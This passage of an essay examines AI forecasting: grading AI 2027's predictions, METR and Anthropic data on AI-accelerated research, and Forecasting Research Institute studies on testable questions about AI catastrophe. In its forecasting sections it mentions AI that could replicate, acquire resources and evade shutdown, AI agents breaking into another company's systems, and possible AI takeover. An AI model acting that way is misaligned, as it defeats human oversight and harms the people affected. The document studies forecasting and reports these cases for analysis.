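| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | Judgment | 0 to 2 months |
| AI automates much of coding in early 2026 | Trend, and first step of takeoff | Authors call this "very on-point" |
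| China's government merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | Judgment about politics | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Best Chinese models are about 6 months behind | Judgment | About 7 months |
| AI makes software research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 1.9 times by the end of the year | Takeoff model | Disputed |

AI 2027 also forecasts that the leading company's revenue will reach $55 billion and its value $2.5 trillion in 2026. These figures too are mostly extensions of trends.

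Only the last row of the table tests the takeoff model. The model relies on the feedback loop in AI research, so the size of the research speed-up is a precursor of takeoff, and AI 2027 predicts how large it should be and when. Lifland said the takeoff forecast mainly helped the authors decide how far apart to place coding automation, full research automation and superintelligence. All three fall in 2027 in the story, so events in 2025 could provide little evidence about whether the spacing was right.

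### Grading the forecast

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), written by Lifland and Kokotajlo for the AI Futures Project, the organization behind the scenario, compares the pace of each measure with its pace in the scenario. A pace of 1 means the measure is moving as fast as it did in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company was worth $500 billion two months later, but OpenAI took about six months to reach that value, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

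In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. The scenario's takeoff fills 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. They divided both figures by 0.65 to get 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after allowing for this they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

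A July 2026 note raised the estimated pace to about 75%. In August, AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. At that pace, by mid-2027 the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

The average depends heavily on which predictions are counted and how they are grouped. The February grading covered fifteen separate predictions, with a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, the graders preferred to average by category, which gave 65%. This seems sensible, and it made them look worse. In August, though, they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the failed one about SWE-bench. Dropping old predictions makes sense if the question is how fast AI is moving now, but it also means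 that the rise from 65% partly reflects a change in what they measured.

Another score depends on which AI 2027 curve one uses. For coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the forecast's model and 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally published, which contained an error. A critic could fairly judge the forecast by the published curve, but someone interested in the model would prefer the corrected one.

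One loosely worded prediction in *AI 2027* was hard for its authors to grade. It said that by late 2025 AIs in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users deliberately prompted them. Grok then called itself MechaHitler, but users had encouraged some of the behavior, so the authors weren't sure whether it counted against the prediction. To their credit, they listed it as a possible failure and published their calculations. Because the predictions are dated, outsiders can grade them too. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) did so in July 2025, when about 13% of the time to the story's fully self-improving AI had passed.

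The pace has a more serious limitation, which independent grading would not remove. A forecast that benchmarks, revenue and computing power will grow at 65% of the predicted speed for twenty years, with no takeoff at any point, would fit the February results just as well. Using the pace to push back the predicted dates assumes that the scenario is right about what will happen and wrong only about how fast, so a pace of 65% is no evidence that the takeoff is coming later. The graders do say that one should first check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely," but the two forecasts predict much the same results until the takeoff.

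The research speed-up would distinguish them, and AI 2027 scored very badly on it. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders discussed why progress on this measure was only 17% of the predicted pace. He explained that this was mostly because the forecasters had revised their estimate of the starting point. AI 2027 predates a randomized trial by METR in which experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. After reading the trial, the forecasters decided that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed. So although AI had improved during the year, their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally believed for the beginning of the story.

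### "AI as Normal Technology"

In the same month as AI 2027, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay defending a slow version of the continuity view. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as companies learn to use it and researchers learn from how it performs in the world. They still consider AI important. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, electricity and the internet are also normal technologies in their sense.

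They expect AI to do very well on tests long before it can replace the people whose work the tests imitate. An AI that fixes software bugs better than any human, for example, may still be unable to do a software engineer's job. They expect people to do many jobs better than the best AI for at least the next fifty years. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

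In July 2025 members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term disagreements that they held strongly. They couldn't find any. They then wrote a joint statement with Nicholas Carlini, who prepared the first draft. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists what they agreed on, including these expectations:

- AI may match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
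- AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight on an ordinary website, at the end of 2029.
- AI that can do virtually everything humans can, which they call strong AGI, will probably not arrive before 2029.
- Until then AI will be a normal technology, and automating part of AI research will speed up the whole only moderately, because some other part will hold it back.

Even then, the agreement on strong AGI was fragile. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030, so he gave it a fairly high chance of arriving earlier, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was much further away. If, to use invented figures, he had given it a 40% chance of arriving before 2029 and they had given it 2%, both sides could have signed the statement that it would "probably" not arrive by then. But its arrival would have favored his forecast by 20 to 1, and its absence would have favored theirs by about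 1.6 to 1.

Benchmarks were less useful for distinguishing between the forecasters' views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so long-run views can affect early forecasts. But people can also expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean. According to Epoch AI, this disagreement is a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company Barnett helped found. It also divides Lifland from Narayanan and Kapoor. When all of them expect AI to do well on a benchmark, a high score has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely favors one view over another.

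Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, the ability to design and build its own successors. Even then, they think outside bottlenecks such as the need for real-world data would prevent superintelligence. So, like AI 2027, they regard the automation of AI research as the development to watch, although they didn't say how much it would change their minds.

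### Which trend to extend

People who extrapolate don't all get the same answer for the next few years, though the joint statement makes it sound as if they do. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR found that the horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, but every 89 days when measured from 2024.

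The next table extends both trends from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 17 hours | 64 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 83 hours | 1,420 hours |

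After two years, one forecaster expects AI to handle tasks that take a person about a week and a half of work, and the other expects tasks of about 35 weeks, though both drew a straight line on the same graph. Someone who says the trend will continue hasn't made a prediction until she says when her trend starts. The success rate also matters, since at 80% instead of 50%, Opus 4.5's horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

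Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in its capabilities index, which rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The index has recently risen about 15 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 8. At that earlier rate, the index would have gained about 16 points in the two years after April 2024, but it gained about 30.

That person should count the bend as a trend break, because the index moved well away from the old line. Drawing a new line from April 2024 and saying progress had been on trend all along would be choosing the graph after the fact, which Yudkowsky had warned against.

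A gradual rise in the rate still fits the continuity view well, because Christiano's forecast of shorter and shorter doublings of world output already included acceleration. A faster rate is also very different from the sudden change in effects that Yudkowsky expects. But it does refute forecasts of steady growth at the old rate, and people with a continuity view should stop citing that steadiness as a success.

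The result of Christiano's test for breaks depends on the scale. He suggested looking for a year with four times as much change as any previous year. METR's horizon went from an average of 1.9 doublings a year over the whole series to 4.1 a year since 2024, which is a little more than twice as fast. The increase over the years before 2024 was larger, because the average for the whole series includes the fast years. But a horizon that doubles every 89 days grows by about 17 times as many minutes each year as in the year before, so on that scale the test would find a break every year even if the curve were perfectly smooth.

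Forecasts that extend a trend can also underestimate progress. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026. He reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) that his figures were too low. A threshold theorist could fairly say that the people who extrapolated weren't rewarded this time.

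However, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the August post, doesn't predict that an early bend will mark the takeoff. According to a footnote, progress should look exponential for some time and grow faster than that only as AI approaches full automation of coding. Until then, the post's model gives much the same curve as an ordinary extrapolation. This makes the next bend, and its cause, more informative than the bend in 2024.

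### METR's report of November 2026

METR reported another acceleration on 5 November 2026, after examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still ran the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

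The result resembles the earlier warning sign, in which algorithmic progress grows faster than its outside inputs as the feedback strengthens. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this measure five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. In February, it had been their worst measure.

The story's figure of 1.9 times by the end of 2026 refers only to software research, whereas the 1.7 refers to overall progress, which also depends on computing power. As a made-up example, if half of the progress had come from growth in computing power and AI had sped up only the other half, that half would need to go 2.4 times as fast to give 1.7 overall. Since 2.4 is above the story's 1.9, an overall figure of 1.7 can be ahead of schedule.

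Lifland and his colleagues did not expect this result. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November was less than 4%. Someone who had given it 20% would have put more than five times as much probability on what happened. The story they wrote in 2025 therefore matched the result better than the probabilities they published in 2026. This makes it harder to give them credit for the story, because the probabilities were what they believed. They looked for the mistake in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

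The measurement is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true acceleration could be between 1.3 and 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

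Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

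Even the shape of the trend depends on private data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. That reading doesn't fit the data once unreleased models are included. People who ask for early tests usually assume that everyone will be able to see the results, but in this case public data alone would not have settled whether there was only a single jump.

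The report also counts somewhat against the joint statement, in which both groups agreed that partial automation would not speed up AI research dramatically. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they would expect benchmarks to exaggerate progress on easily checked tasks, where scores rose faster, and that AI was still working mostly as a tool. This answer is a reasonable defense of their view about jobs and the economy, but a weaker defense of the claim about research, since better scores are part of what AI research is trying to produce.

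After AI 2027 was published, Christiano predicted very rapid progress soon, said that AIs might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Christiano is the best-known defender of the continuity view, and he now expects events to move about as fast as many threshold theorists expected.

In 2025, Lifland and his colleagues agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that the world would probably still look much the same in early 2029. The two groups now disagree about the near term. Lifland and his colleagues think that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a skeptical forecast, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end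 of 2027. It would need to specify whether that prediction is already false if a company improves its AI twice as fast with AI's help.

The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although Lifland and his colleagues urge companies to slow down. If a long pause begins in 2027 and full automation doesn't arrive, that outcome won't refute either side. The two sides could agree beforehand on how large a slowdown would void the test.

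## Experiments that searched for near-term tests both sides accept

At the July 2025 workshop, the forecasters behind AI 2027 and their critics had two days to find a near-term disagreement. Two years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had spent eight weeks on a similar search with different participants.

The institute wanted to explain a result from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups did often agree about AI's next few years.

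The institute therefore organized an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to settle in advance what evidence would change each side's views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited two groups of eleven. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had each put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

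In April and May 2023, the median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and pairs from opposite groups met on video calls, where they summarized each other's views and looked for tests. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

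The median skeptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%, while the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Much of this mild convergence had little to do with the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Members of each group could also describe the other side's best arguments much as that side did, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

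The groups differed over catastrophe, which is a different question from continuity. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and concerned participants often reasoned from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. But someone can expect a gradual catastrophe, as in Barnett's 2023 scenario. The study is therefore better evidence about the demand for testable predictions than about the continuity view.

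### What a question is worth

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 events that might happen by 2030 and would change somebody's estimate of how likely catastrophe is. They turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and participants spent about an hour on each of a few others. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if the event happened.

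A likelihood ratio measures how much a known result should change someone's mind. Choosing a question beforehand requires averaging over the possible results. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her estimate to 28%. Her possible future estimates have to average out to 20%, so her estimate must drop to about 15.7% if AI doesn't show this.

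The next step is to measure how much she gains from each change. If her old probability was *q* and her new one, *p*, is right, the gain in bits is

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This is the average improvement in her score under a rule that scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Going from 20% to 28% gains Alice 0.0265 bits, and going from 20% to 15.7% gains her 0.0088 bits. The value of the question is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is:

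0.35 × 0.0265 + 0.65 × 0.0088 = 0.015 bits

If an infallible oracle told Alice whether the catastrophe would come, she would gain 0.72 bits of information on average. Her question provides about 2.1% of that maximum, a small share but about as good as the questions the concerned group ranked highest.

Dramatic events score low on this measure if forecasters think they are very unlikely. The median skeptic said that two disasters in which AIs killed large and growing numbers of people by 2030 would raise the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median skeptic also gave those disasters a 0.25% chance, so asking about them scored almost nothing. The skeptics' view was still falsifiable in Popper's sense, since they had named an observation that would count heavily against it. A view can be falsifiable in this way even if no likely event would count much against it.

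### The questions for 2030

The table shows median forecasts for some of the events and how much the median member of each group expected to learn, as a percentage of the maximum. The likelihood ratios compare the two groups' medians.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio for the concerned group if it happens | Value to concerned | Value to skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 3% | 6.7 to 1 | 2.43% | 0% |
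| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 5.8 to 1 | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 to 1 | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 6 to 1 | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 | 0% | 0% |
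| US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more | 25% | 10% | 2.5 to 1 | 0% | 0% |

Each group's most valuable question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. One group's question was about five alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Ngo. Participants probably thought such people would change their minds only if something important had happened, but they didn't specify what that would be. The question about the researchers is also useless as a shared test, because the median skeptic would ignore their new opinion.

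Unlike the people at the 2025 workshop, these groups disagreed about many near-term questions. On the question about required testing, the outcome would favor the concerned group's forecast by 8 to 1 if the requirement came in and the skeptics' by 4.5 to 1 if it did not. Christiano and Yudkowsky would have welcomed such a question. Yet the median participant in each group would not change their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, whatever the answer.

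A near-term test can show which group forecasts better without showing anything about how AI would behave once it was far more capable than people. An outsider might still trust the better forecasters about catastrophe, but only if skill at near-term questions carries over to questions about catastrophe. People who demand early tests often assume that a disagreement over near-term events will also be a disagreement about catastrophe.

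Economic growth was a poor test for another reason, since participants disagreed about how it would affect the risk of catastrophe. They also considered whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, which is close to what Christiano used to define a slow takeoff. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the skeptics gave it 2%, and the concerned group found the question more valuable than any question for 2030. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect.

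Both readings are reasonable. Growth that fast would show that AI had become very powerful, but surviving such a year would also be some evidence that people could control it. The two groups therefore expected to disagree more once they knew the answer. The output test may separate Christiano's view from Yudkowsky's, but its result wouldn't settle how worried people should be.

The exact order of the questions means little because each group had only eleven people. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled their participants, only a few of the top questions reliably kept their ranks.

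### Closing 5% of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether a question would bring two people closer together by comparing their present disagreement with the disagreement they could expect once they knew the answer. The best question was the one about AI that can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The organization now called METR, or a similar one, would settle it. In 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant, some version of this question was expected to narrow the gap more than any other.

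For the pair in the middle of the range, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, the numbers were these:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Blake and Yael gave the finding different probabilities, so Rosenberg and colleagues combined their odds to get about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. The reduction is 5.35% on the logarithmic measure that the study uses.

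Yael's and Blake's estimates would converge mainly if the evaluators found nothing, because Yael would then become less worried. If the evaluators did find the abilities, Yael's estimate would rise much more than Blake's, leaving them further apart. Other skeptics' estimates would rise more than Blake's. The median skeptic's would go from 0.1% to 1%, but that skeptic saw only a 1% chance of the evaluators finding the abilities.

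If each separate question closed 5% of the remaining gap, it would take about fourteen questions to halve it. That estimate is probably too hopeful, because an AI that can evade shutdown will often have other dangerous abilities, so the answers would overlap. Nobody asked the participants what they would think if several surprising events happened together.

Arithmetic partly explains such small changes. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. One skeptic thought there was about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change his own estimate, almost certainly upwards. He concluded by the same reasoning that it was probably too low, and immediately raised it tenfold.

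The concerned group's answers weaken the charge that their view yields no predictions. The median member would lower their forecast from 25% to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution in principle, and to 9% if countries enforced a pause of six months or more on AI research. Members also thought that years without the dangerous abilities should reassure people a little. But they gave the solution and the pause only a 5% chance each, so they did not expect their forecasts to change much. The group's eleven members were also chosen partly because they communicate well, so they may have been more willing to name such events than other people who fear a catastrophe.

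### Expected and actual changes of mind

All of these values depend on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened, and some evidence from the study suggests that they do not. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would change their estimates little, but three of them had just lowered theirs because of the political reaction to AI, one from 60% to 30%.

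Answers also depended on how long participants spent on them. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant said that the two growing disasters would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. When participants spent about an hour on a similar question, the median answer was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disasters. A few might have decided on reflection that disasters would make governments act, but participants hardly shared one opinion, since their answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

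The question's wording was also ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether an AI would count as evading shutdown if its copies restarted one another, or whether it would have to break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder. In the attack of July 2026, AI agents got into another company's systems, but that alone would not meet all three conditions. People's answers could differ even if they agreed about each case, because those who expected little danger might imagine an event that only technically counts, while those who expected more might imagine an AI fighting off a government.

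*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* makes a related objection to comparing answers this way. If Jane and her opponent divide the future into different sets of events, a list of questions may fit neither person's reasoning. The paper suggests that each of them also fill in the other's model with their own probabilities. That could show whether they disagree about the chance of one event or about which events matter, which a single final estimate cannot show.

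### Trees of conditional questions

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to get better questions by asking experts to draw conditional trees. A conditional tree is a simplified network of events in which each event's probability depends on what happened before it. An expert starts from an outcome such as extinction and works back to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the study ran from May 2022 to October 2023.

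A small invented tree shows why events before 2030 may say little about 2100. Suppose that a warning sign by 2030 would raise the chance of a dangerous AI by 2050 from 20% to 40%, and that a dangerous AI would raise the chance of catastrophe by 2100 from 1% to 10%. Suppose also that the sign matters only because of what it says about 2050. The chance of catastrophe is then

- with the warning sign: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%
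- without it: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

The event in 2050 changes the risk tenfold, but the warning sign changes it by a factor of only about 1.6. Each uncertain step between the sign and the outcome makes the sign weaker evidence. A short takeoff has fewer steps, as Christiano could reply, but it would also leave people less time to use the warning.

McCaslin and colleagues collected 75 questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and a few superforecasters. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much they would learn from each answer about whether AI would cause extinction by 2100. For comparison, they did the same for the most active AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites.

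This suggests that many popular forecasting questions about AI are poor tests of the dispute. People can build excellent records by forecasting benchmark scores for years without addressing the reasons others fear AI. Critics of doom theories also have less excuse for accepting the available questions, since a few hours of interviews produced better ones.

A question nine times as good as a typical one may still be worth little. If a typical question from a forecasting site were worth 0.05% of the maximum, one nine times as good would be worth only 0.45%. Also, all eight people who judged the questions were superforecasters. In the adversarial collaboration, what mattered to the skeptics often didn't matter to the concerned group, so questions that superforecasters find informative may not be informative to people who expect a catastrophe.

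The ultimate question also differed slightly. On Metaculus, the institute asked whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, and invited the public to forecast both that and the four most informative earlier events. Others can at least check whether the questions seem as useful to them.

The format of a question can also hide the disagreement between the two sides. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* criticizes another of the institute's surveys, which asked experts to choose between slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 and had no "none of these" option. A threshold theorist who expected slow progress until 2030 and a sudden takeoff in 2031 would have had to pick the slow scenario, as would someone who expected slow progress and no takeoff at all.

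### How the forecasts of 2022 turned out

The adversarial collaboration and *Conditional Trees* both measured what people expected to learn. The 2022 tournament has begun to show how accurate skeptics and experts were about events that have since happened. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute graded 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The tournament had 169 participants and, by the institute's count, 172 questions.

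Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results on three benchmarks and to a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 |
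| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 |

The experts' forecast for the gold medal was close to the 8% chance Christiano gave it in the bet he lost. In 2022 the median expert expected the medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035.

The four results were not independent, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all of them. If they had been, together they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but the true figure is much closer to that for a single result. Even so, these tests about AI went against the skeptics, the group that was less worried about it, and anyone who says that near-term tests are bound to favor skeptics needs to explain that result.

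Yudkowsky may still be right that near-term tests reward people who extrapolate. A superforecaster could have given the gold medal a 2.3% chance because she projected a trend at too slow a rate or because she expected it to stop. Like the olympiad bet, the results are also better evidence of how fast AI was improving than of how smoothly.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The institute also found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of existential risk.

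This is the most direct evidence on whether skill at near-term forecasting carries over to the question of catastrophe, and it gives little support to settling that question by comparing track records. It also counts against concerned experts who might cite their better forecasts of AI as a reason to believe their estimates of extinction. However, accuracy on 38 questions is partly luck, which makes a real correlation between skill and worry harder to detect. If the true correlation were 0.3, but skill accounted for only 30% of the variation in scores, the observed correlation would be about 0.16, which is easy to miss. Most of the tournament's questions were also still unresolved.
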